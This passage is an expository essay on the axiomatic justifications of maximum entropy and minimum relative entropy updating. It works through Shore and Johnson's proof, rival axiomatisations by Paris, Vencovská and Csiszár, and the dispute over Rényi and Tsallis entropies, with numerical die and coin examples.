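Let p be the prior, I the new information, and p∘I the posterior that a method produces from them. The circle stands for the method, which could be MaxEnt or the rule that leads to Jaynes's straight line. The information is always a constraint that confines the posterior to some set of distributions. For the loaded die, p is uniform and I is "the mean is 4.5".

The first axiom, uniqueness, requires p∘I to be a single distribution for any prior p and any information I. Shore and Johnson therefore consider only information that confines the posterior to a closed and convex set, which rules out the earlier coin example, where the credence in heads must be either 0.2 or 0.8.

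Invariance requires that a change of coordinates make no difference. If Γ translates a problem from one set of coordinates into another, then

(Γp)∘(ΓI) = Γ(p∘I).

Shore and Johnson's invariance axiom requires that solving a problem and then changing its coordinates give the same result as changing the coordinates first. If a die is renumbered from the other end, so that a one becomes a six, a mean of 4.5 becomes 2.5, and the new posterior must be the mirror image of the old one. For continuous quantities, the axiom rules out maximising the entropy integral −∫ q log q without a prior. Suppose we know only that a square's side is between 0 and 1 metre. Maximising this integral over the side gives a probability of 0.5 that the side is below half a metre. Maximising it over the area gives 0.25 for the same proposition, which is equivalent to the area being below a quarter of a square metre.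 Including a prior in the formula makes the two calculations agree, because the prior changes along with the coordinates.

System independence concerns two systems with separate priors p₁ and p₂ and separate information I₁ and I₂:

(p₁p₂)∘(I₁ and I₂) = (p₁∘I₁)(p₂∘I₂).

Treating independent systems separately and multiplying the results should give the same answer as treating them jointly. For example, suppose the prior for two coins makes all four joint results equally likely, and one learns that the credence in heads should be 0.6 for the first coin and 0.7 for the second. Treating the coins separately and multiplying gives two heads a credence of 0.42. The straight-line rule, which minimises Σ q(i)² when the prior is uniform, gives two heads only 0.40 when applied to the four joint results. It also makes the credence that the second coin lands heads 0.667 if the first does and 0.75 if it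 doesn't, although nothing in the prior or the new information connects the coins. MaxEnt gives 0.42 by both routes.

Subset independence concerns a partition into cells S₁, S₂ and so on. Let M be information that fixes the credence in each cell, let Iⱼ be information about the distribution inside cell Sⱼ, and let I be all the Iⱼ together. Then

[p∘(I and M)] given Sⱼ = (p given Sⱼ)∘Iⱼ.

Suppose we initially think a die is fair, then learn that our credence in a high face (four, five or six) should be 0.8 and that the expected value given a high face is 5.2. We can update over all six faces at once, or we can apply the mean of 5.2 to the high faces alone and bring in the 0.8 afterwards. Minimum relative entropy updating gives the same result both ways: conditional on a high face, the credences in four, five and six are 0.238, 0.323 and 0.438. These conditional credences would be the same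 if our credence in a high face were 0.3.

When we have no new information about what is inside the cells, the axiom requires our credences conditional on each cell to stay the same, which is Jeffrey conditioning. Hunter, following Skyrms, describes cases in which learning a cell's probability also gives us information about what is inside it.

### The proof

The proof looks for a function H(q,p) such that the posterior is always the permitted q with the smallest value of H. Its first step uses subset independence. When one divides credence among the high faces, the best division cannot depend on the credences in the low faces. So the rate at which H trades credence in a four against credence in a five can depend only on what is true of the high faces. This must hold however one groups the faces, and it eliminates any interaction between them. H therefore ranks distributions in the same order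 as a sum with one term for each face:

Σ f(q(i), p(i)).

Invariance under renumbering makes the function f the same for every face. H need not itself be a sum. For example, the order-2 Rényi entropy, −log Σ q(i)², is not a sum, but it ranks distributions in the same order as −Σ q(i)², so it selects the same posterior.

The second step uses invariance in full. For a continuous quantity the sum becomes an integral, ∫ f(q(x), p(x)) dx, where q and p are now densities. A change of coordinates that stretches the scale near some point by a factor J divides both densities there by J and multiplies the width dx by J. For the integral to stay the same,

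J·f(q/J, p/J) = f(q, p).

This has to hold for any J, so let J equal p. Then f(q,p) = p·f(q/p, 1), and apart from a factor of p only the ratio q/p matters. Write F(s) for f(s,1). The quantity to minimise is now

Σ p(i)·F(q(i)/p(i)).

On a finite list, a change of coordinates can only reorder the possibilities, so the stretching argument from the continuous case doesn't apply. But if the prior is uniform, every p(i) is the same number, and the sum already has the form that argument would give. Shore and Johnson therefore prove the result for MaxEnt directly as well as deriving it from the general theorem.

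System independence then determines F. Let u be the derivative of F. With Lagrange multipliers, as in the die problem, the solution under a constraint on the mean of some quantity a(i) satisfies

u(q(i)/p(i)) = α + λa(i).

For two systems considered jointly, with one constraint on each, the right-hand side becomes a constant plus a term that depends only on the state of the first system and a term that depends only on the state of the second. Let s₁ and s₂ be the ratios of posterior to prior when one treats the systems separately. By system independence the joint ratio is s₁s₂, so u(s₁s₂) must be a function of s₁ plus a function of s₂. If we differentiate such a sum first with respect to s₁ and then with respect to s₂, the result is zero. Doing the same to u(s₁s₂) gives u′(s₁s₂) + s₁s₂·u″(s₁s₂). With s = s₁s₂,

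u′(s) + s·u″(s) = 0.

The left side is the derivative of s·u′(s), so s·u′(s) is a constant A, and hence u(s) = A log s + B. Integrating gives F(s) = A·s log s + (B − A)s + C. We multiply by the prior and add up over the possibilities. Since both distributions sum to 1, the last two terms contribute only a constant:

Σ p(i)·F(q(i)/p(i)) = A·D(q,p) + constant.

The constant A must be positive for the solution to be a minimum, so minimising H is equivalent to minimising relative entropy. For the straight-line rule, F(s) = s² and u(s) = 2s, so the left side of the differential equation is 2 instead of zero.

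The derivation depends heavily on this step's strong reading of system independence. Uffink rejects that reading, and Jizba and Korbel find in *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* that the axioms allow a family of entropies, which they name after Uffink.

### Checking that relative entropy passes

The argument so far excludes every other rule but does not show that minimizing relative entropy satisfies the axioms. Uniqueness holds because if two permitted distributions tied for the lowest relative entropy, an equal mixture of them would also be permitted and would have a lower value. Invariance holds because D(q,p) averages the logarithm of a ratio of densities, and changing coordinates does not alter that ratio.

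System independence follows from an identity. If q is any joint distribution for two systems and q₁ and q₂ are its separate distributions for each, then

D(q, p₁p₂) = D(q₁,p₁) + D(q₂,p₂) + D(q, q₁q₂).

Constraints on each system alone affect only q₁ and q₂. The last term measures the dependence between the systems, and choosing q = q₁q₂ always makes it zero. Minimising the total therefore means minimising the first two terms separately. For the two coins, the straight-line rule's joint distribution has the same q₁ and q₂ but a last term of 0.004 nats.

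A similar identity gives subset independence:

D(q,p) = D(m,r) + Σ mⱼ·D(q given Sⱼ, p given Sⱼ),

where m lists the new credences in the cells and r the old ones. If the evidence fixes m, the first term is constant and the problem breaks up into one minimisation per cell. In the example with the high and low faces, moving credence between the cells costs 0.193 nats and raising the mean of the high faces costs 0.8 × 0.030 = 0.024.

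The theorem covers constraints that fix or bound an expected value, and any combination of these that some distribution can satisfy. These include constraints on credences in events and on conditional credences, since a credence of 0.7 in A given E means that the credence in "A and E" is 0.7 times the credence in E. The theorem does not cover the constraint that two tosses are independent, because a mixture of two distributions that each make the tosses independent usually makes them dependent, so the permitted set is not convex. The theorem also takes the constraints as given, so it does not support the constraint rule.

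### A ranking of positive quantities

Shore and Johnson's assumption that there is something to minimise needs a reason of its own, and Skilling's proposal to rank the candidate distributions by preference was an attempt to give one. In *The axioms of maximum entropy* (1988), he used close relatives of Shore and Johnson's axioms on coordinates, subsets and systems, but applied them to any positive quantity that adds up over regions, not only to probability. He had in mind the brightness of the points in an image that an astronomer wants to reconstruct from incomplete data. Brightness need not sum to 1, so the function needs two extra terms:

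Σ [q(i) log(q(i)/p(i)) − q(i) + p(i)].

For probabilities these terms cancel and relative entropy remains.

Caticha adapted the approach to updating credences. He calls his search for the right ranking eliminative induction, because it discards candidates until only one is left. He presents the result as a tool designed to apply universally and to take account of both the value of prior information and the special place of independence in science. Someone with a different purpose could reasonably want a different tool.

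### Common sense without a function

In the mid-1980s the logician Jeff Paris became interested in expert systems, programs meant to reason from knowledge obtained from specialists. An expert can usually supply only some of the probabilities, and the program needs a way to fill in the rest. Paris and Alena Vencovská asked what a sensible way of doing this would have to be like. They published their theorem in 1990. The setting is a finite language with a handful of propositions. The knowledge is a set of constraints, and an "inference process" is any rule that selects one of the probability functions that satisfy them. Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II*, lists the principles:

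- Renaming: the names of the propositions make no difference.
- Irrelevance: knowledge in an entirely separate vocabulary makes no difference. News about a train leaves credences about the die alone.
- Obstinacy: learning something one already believes makes no difference.
- Relativisation: if one knows the probability of a high face, the credences in four, five and six don't depend on what one knows about the low faces.
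- Independence: if one knows only the probability of c, and the probabilities of a and of b given c, then a and b are independent given c. With 0.6 for a and 0.7 for b, the credence in both is 0.42 given c.
- Continuity: a small change in the constraints makes only a small change in the credences.

MaxEnt is the only inference process that obeys all six principles, provided that the permitted set is closed and convex. Most of the principles have a counterpart in Shore and Johnson. Obstinacy does not, because any rule that minimises a function already has this property. The lowest point of a region is also the lowest point of any smaller region that contains that point. Paris (2014), in *What You See Is What You Get*, stresses that Shore and Johnson assumed that inference minimises some function and then identified the function, while he and Vencovská assumed only that the agent makes some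 choice. He also denies the accusation that they invented the principles in order to arrive at MaxEnt.

Obstinacy is the principle that people resist most readily. Someone who knows nothing relevant about a coin has credence 0.5 in heads, then adds the constraint that heads is at least as likely as tails. Obstinacy requires the credence to stay at 0.5, which already satisfies the new constraint. Critics find 0.75 more reasonable because it is the middle of the range from 0.5 to 1. Paris thinks that they are estimating the coin's objective probability. If all values between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, 0.75 is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. But MaxEnt produces degrees of belief, and someone who merely acknowledges a consequence of his own beliefs has no reason to revise them. Paris concedes that a report of 750 heads in 1,000 tosses could persuade him to abandon 0.5,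 but such a report contains much more information than the constraint does.

Taking the middle has another drawback. The rule behind it, the centre of mass process, averages all the permitted probability functions with equal weight. Suppose the language also contains a second proposition, "the train will be late", about which nobody knows anything. There are now four basic possibilities, and averaging over the functions that give heads at least 0.5 lowers the credence in heads from 0.75 to 0.688, although nothing about the coin has changed. MaxEnt gives 0.5 in both languages. Logicians call the requirement that the centre of mass process fails here language invariance. *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* (2015) notes that the process was well known and popular before anyone formulated this requirement.

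Paris (1998), in *Common Sense and Maximum Entropy*, reduced the list to a single slogan, that essentially similar problems should have essentially similar solutions. This is close to Shore and Johnson's guiding principle, and the argument then depends on when two problems count as essentially similar. Paris claims the result only "within the rather narrow context" of his framework, which requires the constraints to contain everything relevant that the agent knows but includes no test of relevance. He admits he has only a gut feeling that information about his dog has no bearing on the throw of a die.

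### Csiszár's two families

The information theorist Imre Csiszár approached the question through inverse problems, in which one has to recover a list of numbers from too few linear measurements. His *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (1991) considers three versions, in which the unknown numbers may be any numbers, any positive numbers, or probabilities. Like Paris and Vencovská, he begins with a selection rule and does not assume that it minimises a function. His results show which rival rules each axiom excludes.

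Csiszár's *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008) summarises them. The regularity axioms require a rule to keep the prior if it fits the evidence, to be obstinate, and to respond continuously to changes in the constraints, and they add a technical condition. The locality axiom is a form of subset independence. A rule is regular and local exactly when it minimises a sum, with one term for each possibility, of some measure of distance from the prior. The existence of a function to minimise, which Shore and Johnson assumed, therefore follows from the axioms. For probabilities, the theorem needs at least five possibilities.

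Two further axioms each narrow the choice of distance:

- Transitivity: learning part of the evidence and then the whole of it leads to the same posterior as learning the whole at once. The rules that satisfy this minimise a Bregman distance, a family that includes ordinary squared distance.
- Weak scaling: if the evidence fixes only the total credence in two possibilities, they share it in proportion to their prior credences. The rules that satisfy this minimise an f-divergence, which has the form that Shore and Johnson reached after their second step, Σ p(i)·F(q(i)/p(i)).

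Relative entropy is the only measure in both families. Transitivity excludes, for example, the rule that minimises Σ q(i)²/p(i), which is the straight-line rule with a prior added and has the form of an f-divergence. Suppose one starts with a fair die, and the evidence is that the mean is 4.5 and the credence in a six is 0.4. One can use both facts at once, or first use the mean alone and then both facts.

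| Rule and route | Credences for faces 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Relative entropy, in one step or two | 0.067, 0.087, 0.112, 0.145, 0.188, 0.400 |
| Σ q²/p, in one step | 0.060, 0.090, 0.120, 0.150, 0.180, 0.400 |
| Σ q²/p, in two steps | 0.035, 0.102, 0.145, 0.162, 0.155, 0.400 |

Under the rival rule, a person's credence in a one is 0.035 instead of 0.060 if they learn the mean first, even though the total evidence is the same.

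When the unknowns may be negative, as with an electrical signal, similar axioms lead to least squares instead. Csiszár's strategy leads to entropy when the unknowns are positive and the rule respects proportions, so it does not favour entropy from the start.

### What a uniqueness theorem can establish

Anyone who accepts Shore and Johnson's axioms, and assumes that the method minimises something, must use minimum relative entropy updating. A person can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting at least one of the premises, and the theorem does not show whether that would be a mistake. Hunter values results of this type because they replace a question about a formula with a question about simpler conditions, but he thinks they are only as convincing as each condition. He doubts that subset independence is obviously true, and he rests his own case on the argument from least information. Anyone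 convinced by that argument has a reason to accept subset independence, since the rule satisfies it, but using the axiom to support the rule would then be circular.

This worry can be partly answered. When the evidence says nothing about the distribution within each cell, subset independence is Jeffrey conditioning, which people can find convincing without having heard of entropy. They can also find system independence convincing when the two systems are plainly unrelated, such as a coin and a train. But the axioms are much less familiar when the evidence consists of expected values, and most of the theorem's content concerns that case.

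A looser defence compares MaxEnt with its rivals. *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* grants that philosophers can challenge some of Paris and Vencovská's principles individually, but considers MaxEnt a "gold standard" because no other known inference process satisfies an equally convincing set. Rivals such as the straight-line rule, the rules based on Rényi entropies and a refined version of the centre of mass process each satisfy many of the principles but not all. A doubtful axiom damages this defence less than it would a strict proof, but the conclusion is also weaker, because being the best known rule does not make MaxEnt compulsory.

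Shalizi makes a different complaint in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*. On a first reading of Csiszár's 1991 paper, he found no theorem showing that inferences obeying the axioms will be accurate or reliable. The theorems only describe the methods that obey the axioms, and the same is true of Shore and Johnson's theorem. Suppose the loaded die shows only fours and fives, equally often. MaxEnt gives a six a probability of 0.347, while a careless person who always splits all the credence between the two faces nearest the mean is exactly right. People who obey the axioms but start from different priors can also reach different credences in a six from the same evidence, and at most one of these can match the die.

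Defenders reply that a method of inference should at least be consistent. Adom Giffin writes in his thesis *Maximum Entropy* (2008), supervised by Caticha, that "if a process of guessing or inference is inconsistent, then it is foolish." A method that gives two heads a credence of 0.40 by one route and 0.42 by another must be wrong on at least one of them, whatever the coins are like. Accuracy cannot be guaranteed in a comparable way, because the accuracy of a credence in rolling a six depends on the die, and the evidence leaves the die largely unknown.

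The reply works against a method that contradicts itself, but the axioms require more than the absence of contradiction. Someone could use the straight-line rule but only ever apply it to both coins jointly. He would then have a single credence in two heads, 0.40, and would not contradict himself. He would violate the judgement that the coins are separate problems and may therefore be solved separately. That judgement is attractive, and there is a practical case for it too, since nobody can take every system in the world into account before forming an opinion about one coin. But it is a claim about what is relevant to what, and it does not follow from logic alone.

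Paris writes that if MaxEnt's probabilities seem contrary to common sense, then either the relevant knowledge or MaxEnt itself needs re-evaluating. Someone who cannot believe that the loaded die is more than four times as likely to land on five as on one should therefore first look for something they know about dice that the constraint left out. If they find nothing and still cannot believe it, they have to give up one of the theorem's axioms.

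## Whether the axioms single out Shannon entropy

Shore and Johnson's proof reaches relative entropy only in its last step, where they apply system independence. Karbelkar (1986) argued in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference* that consistency alone allows a wider class of rules, of which relative entropy is one. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink made the same objection in 1995. If they are right, someone can meet every reasonable consistency requirement and still assign a different probability to the loaded die landing on six than maximum entropy does.

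### Separate information and independent systems

The axiom concerns two systems with separate priors and separate information. In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1978), the laboratory report in which they first circulated their derivation, Shore and Johnson explain that the joint posterior should be the product of the two separate ones because the priors are independent and the information includes nothing about an interaction. They expect the product "whether or not" the true joint distribution is one. The axiom therefore applies even to systems that are in fact connected, as long as the evidence about them is separate.

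Uffink thought consistency requires much less, namely that if we know two systems are independent, it should make no difference whether we treat them separately or together. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2025), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, agree with him and describe the stronger demand as a hidden assumption that Shore and Johnson made inadvertently. The words "whether or not" suggest that the assumption was deliberate.

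The effect of the weaker axiom shows at the step in Shore and Johnson's proof just before system independence is used, where the rule minimises Σ p(i)·F(q(i)/p(i)) for some unknown function F. Subset independence restricts F more than the proof needed. It requires the conditional credences in four, five and six to be the same whether the credence in a high face is 0.8 or 0.3. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies every ratio q(i)/p(i) among the high faces by the same number, so multiplying the ratios by a constant must not change which division of credence gives the smallest sum. The functions with this property are the powers sʳ and their logarithmic limits, one of which, s log s, gives relative entropy.

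The powers give a family named after the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi relative entropy of order r, for any positive r other than 1, is

Dᵣ(q,p) = (1/(r − 1)) log Σ q(i)ʳ p(i)¹⁻ʳ,

and it approaches D(q,p) as r approaches 1. If the prior is uniform over n possibilities, it equals log n − Rᵣ(q), where

Rᵣ(q) = (1/(1 − r)) log Σ q(i)ʳ

is the Rényi entropy of order r. Order 2 with a uniform prior gives the straight-line rule. Karbelkar's class of rules is essentially the same family, with an exponent s equal to r − 1.

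Every member of the family satisfies the weaker axiom. If q = q₁q₂ and p = p₁p₂, the sum over pairs of outcomes is the product of two separate sums, and the logarithm turns this into an addition:

Dᵣ(q₁q₂, p₁p₂) = Dᵣ(q₁,p₁) + Dᵣ(q₂,p₂).

Someone who knows that the systems are independent has only product distributions to compare, and can minimise the two terms separately whatever the order.

However, if the axiom applied only where someone had learned that two systems are independent, as Uffink reads it, it would have almost no bearing on the constraints that Shore and Johnson's theorem covers, since independence is not one of them.

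### Two coins

Suppose one starts with equal credence in the four joint results of tossing two coins, and then learns that the credence in heads should be 0.7 for each. Let x be the credence in two heads. Each mixed result must then have 0.7 − x and two tails must have x − 0.4, so x can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and nothing else is open. Shannon entropy is greatest at x = 0.49, the product of the separate credences. The order-2 rule minimises

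x² + 2(0.7 − x)² + (x − 0.4)²,

whose derivative, 8x − 3.6, is zero at x = 0.45.

| Entropy maximised | Two heads | Each mixed result | Two tails | Second coin heads, given that the first landed tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.504 | 0.196 | 0.104 | 0.654 |
| Shannon (order 1) | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.700 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.833 |
| Rényi, order 3 | 0.410 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.967 |

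Under the entropy of order 2, seeing the first coin land tails raises the credence that the second will land heads from 0.7 to 0.833. The correlation between the coins is −0.19, although nobody mentioned a connection. A defender of Shannon entropy would call this a clear case of adding information one doesn't have.

Uffink's side can answer that independence was not part of the evidence either. The constraint allows a correlation of zero as well as one of −0.19, and zero is just as definite an opinion. The prior doesn't settle the matter, because two people can share it for different reasons. Someone who is sure that the coins are unconnected gives each of the four results a probability of 1/4, and so does someone who thinks it equally likely that a hidden mechanism makes two fair coins always match or always differ. The axiom treats these two people alike, but a credence of 0.49 in two heads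 is natural only for the first.

This answer defends the right to reject 0.49 better than it defends choosing 0.45. If the credences in heads are s and t, the order-2 rule gives the coins a covariance of −(s − ½)(t − ½), as long as no credence reaches zero. The covariance is zero if either credence is ½ and grows in size as both move away from ½. If both are 0.8, two tails get no credence at all, so someone who saw the first coin land tails would be certain that the second would land heads. Orders below 1 make the correlation positive instead. None of these correlations reflects any information about how the coins are connected, and they could be in separate cities or tied together with string.

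A person who has no idea whether the coins are connected might prefer to keep the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7, or to average over it. Averaging with every x equally likely gives 0.55, which is above Shannon's figure, whereas the order-2 figure is below it. Shore and Johnson's product is most convincing for someone who already believed the coins were unconnected, because the new information gives them no reason to change that belief.

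### The dispute among physicists

Physicists have a practical interest in the question. In 1988 Constantino Tsallis proposed a different entropy, which physicists have since applied to systems with long-range forces or strong correlations:

Tᵣ(p) = (1 − Σ p(i)ʳ)/(r − 1).

For a fixed order, the Tsallis and Rényi entropies rank distributions in the same way, so under the same constraint they select the same distribution. Rényi entropy is additive over independent systems, whereas Tsallis entropy generally is not. For a coin with credence 0.7 in heads, the order-2 Rényi entropy is 0.545 nats, and for two such independent coins it is twice that, 1.089. The order-2 Tsallis entropy is 0.42 for one coin and 0.664 for two. Maximising the Rényi entropy still makes the two coins dependent, so additivity does not guarantee that an entropy is safe to maximise, though people sometimes assume it does.

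In 2013 Steve Pressé and colleagues used Shore and Johnson's axioms to argue that Tsallis's entropy puts biases into the inferred probabilities that the data do not warrant. Tsallis answered in 2015 that the axioms are inadequate for wide classes of complex systems, and Pressé and colleagues replied the same year. In 2019 Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel sided with Uffink in *Physical Review Letters*, arguing that having no information about an interaction is different from having information that there is none. The same year, Thomas Oikonomou and Baris Bagci argued that Rényi entropy, although additive, also produces biases that are not in the data, and Jizba and Korbel published a rebuttal. The two sides agree on the calculations, including that order 2 gives 0.45, but disagree about whether 0.49 is the neutral answer.

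Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, turn Jizba and Korbel's position into advice for scientists. In one example, a trade barrier separates two countries, and an economist knows the average production and consumption of each but nothing that links them. Maximising Shannon entropy makes the two economies independent, although a war, a pandemic or a shortage of some raw material would affect both. Ferro and colleagues therefore recommend a Rényi or Tsallis entropy, which allows correlations.

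An entropy that allows correlations can still give the wrong one. In the coin example, the order and the two biases determined the correlation's size and direction, and the same would be true of the two economies. An economist who expects pandemics to hit both countries can add a variable for pandemics or a constraint on the covariance, and Shannon entropy will then give correlated economies.

Ferro and colleagues' example from ecology has the same weakness. Two plots of forest have entropies of 1.8 and 1.4 nats, and their mutual information is 0.34. Ferro and colleagues measure diversity by the exponential of the joint entropy, the "effective number of species". It is about 25 if one ignores the overlap between the plots and about 17 if one subtracts the 0.34 from the sum of the entropies. But the 0.34 is outside evidence about how the plots are related, and anyone who has it can use it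 with Shannon entropy too.

Ferro and colleagues also propose deciding when to give up Shannon entropy by counting how many configurations a system has as it grows. If the number grows exponentially, Shannon entropy applies, and if it doesn't, they advise using an entropy of another order. They illustrate this with a chain of zeros and ones in which neighbours differ at exactly d places. With d = 2 there are 72 chains of length 10 and 342 of length 20, far fewer than the 72² = 5,184 there would be if the two halves of the longer chain were independent.

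The test seems to confuse two things. The limit on the number of changes applies to the chain as a whole, so it is information that connects the two halves, and Shore and Johnson's axiom does not ask for a product in that case. Maximising Shannon entropy over the permitted chains gives each of the 342 the same credence, and the two halves come out dependent, as they should. Somazzi and Garlaschelli say something close to this. Slow or fast growth should show up in the number of configurations, and so in the choice of constraint, "and not in the expression of the entropy itself". (Somazzi is an author of both papers.)

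Somazzi and Garlaschelli add an axiom for families of entropies, which requires that the entropy of the uniform distribution not depend on the order. For a fair die, every Rényi entropy equals log 6 = 1.792 nats, while the Tsallis entropy of order 2 is 0.833. Of the functions that satisfy Uffink's version of the axioms, only the Rényi entropies also satisfy this one, given that the family must include Shannon's. The axiom leaves the order open but puts all orders on one scale, so one can estimate the order from data by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observations most probable.

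Ferro and colleagues try this on a chain of 100 digits with four changes. They draw 1,000 values for the number of ones, M, from a power law, a distribution with a much heavier tail than the exponential form, and estimate an order of 1.82. They take an order other than 1 as a sign that strong system independence has failed, but the result could equally mean that the constraint used the wrong average. Maximising Shannon entropy with a constraint on the expected value of log(1 + kM), for a suitable constant k, gives exactly the distribution they fitted.

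Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, accepts that different entropies, constraints or dynamics can lead to the same distribution. He recommends choosing an entropy to suit the structure of the system. Boltzmann's counting argument leads to Shannon entropy only if the parts of a system behave like independent tosses. If they depend on each other or on their history, counting the arrangements leads to other formulas. This is a good reason for a physicist to use several entropies. It has less bearing on what someone should believe after learning an expected value, because they can always treat the arrangements as the possibilities and spread credence evenly over those that are allowed.

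### One order for every system

Caticha and Giffin had accepted the weaker axiom in 2006 but still rejected the other entropies. They assumed only that treating two independent systems separately or jointly should give the same result, and they agreed that this leaves a family of rules with one free parameter. They then asked whether the parameter could differ between systems.

Suppose someone uses order 2 for one die and order 1 for another, knows that the dice are independent, and learns that each has a mean of 4.5. Treating the dice separately gives a credence in a six of 0.310 for the first and 0.347 for the second. But the pair is also a system and needs its own order. Order 2 gives 0.310 for both dice, order 1 gives 0.347 for both, and no order gives 0.310 for one and 0.347 for the other. The two dice must therefore share an order, and since any two systems can be paired, every system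 must have the same order.

Knowing the right answer for one system is then enough to fix the order for all systems, and we know it for long runs of die tosses. If all sequences are equally likely and the average is 4.5, ordinary conditioning yields the MaxEnt credences for a single toss from the run, so the order is 1. On this argument, two heads should get credence 0.49 even when nobody knows whether the coins are independent, and Shore and Johnson's strong axiom follows without having to be assumed.

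The argument works well against anyone who offers a Rényi entropy as a general rule for revising beliefs. It is weaker against a physicist who uses the order to describe a particular kind of system and does not claim that one formula applies to every pair of systems. The test case is also questionable, because treating all sequences as equally likely already assumes that the tosses are independent, so the known answer comes from a case without correlations.

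### Invariance under reformulation

Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, try to close Uffink's gap without system independence. Their guiding idea is that a method of inference should return the same answer whenever someone states the same problem in an equivalent form. They illustrate it with a building, in which the task is to infer how many people are in each room. Relative entropy emerges in three stages:

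- **f-divergences.** News about floor 1 should not affect the numbers on floors 2 and 3. Information about whole floors should give the same floor totals as if the rooms did not exist. And if one knows nothing about the rooms, the way a floor's total divides among them should not depend on the total. Any method that meets these conditions has a prior and minimises a sum of the form Σ p(i)·F(q(i)/p(i)), the same form that Shore and Johnson reached after their second step.
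- **α-divergences.** Now suppose that one also knows something about the rooms, for example that the first room on floor 2 has twice as many people as the other two together. The inferred proportions should stay the same when the floor total changes from "between 7 and 12" to 14. This makes F a power or a logarithm, which gives the same rankings as the Rényi relative entropies.
- **Relative entropy.** The same independence should hold however one weights the people. If each occupant of a room pays a certain rent, the total rent of a floor should affect the inferred proportions no more than the total number of people does.

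The last condition rules out Uffink's rivals, but taken at face value it would also rule out relative entropy. The rent example makes it sound like only a small extension of the second condition. The loaded die is the same problem, with faces in place of rooms and spots in place of rent. When the mean is 4.5, minimum relative entropy updating makes each face 1.449 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. When the mean is 5, the factor is 1.877, so the total does affect the proportions.

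The proof depends on a more technical requirement about several weighted totals at once. The posterior that results from taking them into account must be able to serve as the prior for any further question that leaves those totals fixed, and it must be the same whichever weighting one starts from. Among the α-divergences, only relative entropy has this property. Trésor and colleagues observe that their axiom leads to transitivity, the requirement that learning the evidence in stages or all at once should make no difference. Csiszár had already used transitivity to exclude these rivals in 1991, four years before Uffink's paper.

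Appealing to transitivity answers Uffink better than repeating that the coins must be independent, because transitivity makes no claim about how systems are related. Someone who thinks that 0.49 begs the question can still want the order of the evidence not to matter. But transitivity is a new and strong assumption. It requires the posterior to carry forward everything that matters from the prior and the evidence so far. A person who uses a Rényi entropy can reject this requirement, keep the original prior and a list of every constraint learned, and recalculate from the beginning each time. The order of learning then makes no difference to the final credences. However, this person must never lose the list, while someone who minimises relative entropy can forget the old prior and any constraints that still hold in the new evidence.

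Trésor and colleagues also describe their result as following from a single requirement. But the basic invariance only narrows the candidates to the f-divergences, and each of the next two stages adds an independence condition. A critic can therefore accept that equivalent problems deserve equal answers but stop at the second stage, which still allows the whole Rényi family.

They also claim greater generality, saying that earlier axiomatisations, including Shore and Johnson's, work only for finite sets of possibilities. But the main theorem of Shore and Johnson's 1978 report concerns continuous probability densities, and the report treats the finite case afterwards. The proof does pass from finite sums to integrals by an informal limit, and it assumes that the function to be minimised is "well-behaved", so the newer paper can fairly claim more rigour and a wider range of spaces. Trésor and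 colleagues add that, according to Uffink, Shore and Johnson's axioms do not extend to continuous spaces. Their own general result applies to updating from a prior, but their derivation of MaxEnt itself covers only finite sets, because a general space has no natural uniform distribution to start from.

Johnson and Shore (1983) acknowledged that, for a finite list of possibilities, their four axioms do not imply minimum relative entropy updating when the prior is not uniform. For example, the axioms allow a rule that squares every prior credence, rescales the results to sum to 1, and then minimises relative entropy. Under this rule, someone with a credence of 0.5 in a six and 0.1 in each other face of a die would move to 0.833 in a six before learning anything. Johnson and Shore repaired the theorem by adding a fifth axiom, that the posterior equals the prior whenever the prior already fits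 the new information.

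## Evidence that says more than its constraint

The dispute over Rényi entropies concerns system independence, the third of Shore and Johnson's axioms. All the rival rules satisfy the fourth, subset independence, under which new information about the credences of a partition's cells does not change the proportions inside each cell. Hunter doubted this axiom because evidence about the cells is often evidence about their contents too.

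### Jeffrey conditioning from relative entropy

The formula that splits relative entropy into a cost of moving credence between cells and a cost of rearranging it inside them also explains why minimum relative entropy updating agrees with Jeffrey conditioning. The formula holds because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Suppose that cell Sⱼ had credence rⱼ and that the evidence changes it to mⱼ. A possibility i in that cell has

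p(i) = rⱼ · p(i given Sⱼ) and q(i) = mⱼ · q(i given Sⱼ).

So the logarithm of q(i)/p(i) is log(mⱼ/rⱼ) plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two conditional credences. Averaged with weights q(i), the first term is the relative entropy between cells, which the evidence fixes, and the second is the relative entropy within cells. The second term reaches its minimum of zero only when every cell keeps its old proportions, so the minimum is q(i) = mⱼ · p(i given Sⱼ), which is Jeffrey's formula.

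Someone glimpses a die in poor light and becomes 80 per cent confident that it shows an even number. If he keeps the even faces equally likely, and the odd faces too, the relative entropy from the uniform distribution is 0.193 nats, all of it due to the shift between even and odd. If he instead gives half of the 0.8 to the two and a quarter each to the four and the six, the relative entropy rises by 0.047 nats, and nothing in the glimpse justifies the increase.

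### A coin and two doors

Hunter takes his first counterexample from Skyrms. Someone learns that the chance of heads on the next toss of a coin is 2/3, where "chance" means a physical tendency of the coin. Their credences in heads and tails become 2/3 and 1/3. Subset independence requires their credence that the coin came from the US Mint, given that it lands heads, to stay unchanged. But a chance of 2/3 is strong evidence that the coin came from elsewhere, whereas a single head is hardly evidence at all.

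Suppose the prior gives 0.99 to an official coin with a chance of 1/2 and 0.01 to a trick coin with a chance of 2/3. The credence that the coin is official is then 0.987 given heads and 0.993 given tails. Jeffrey conditioning averages these with weights 2/3 and 1/3, giving 0.989. Someone who knows that the chance is 2/3 should have no credence that the coin is official.

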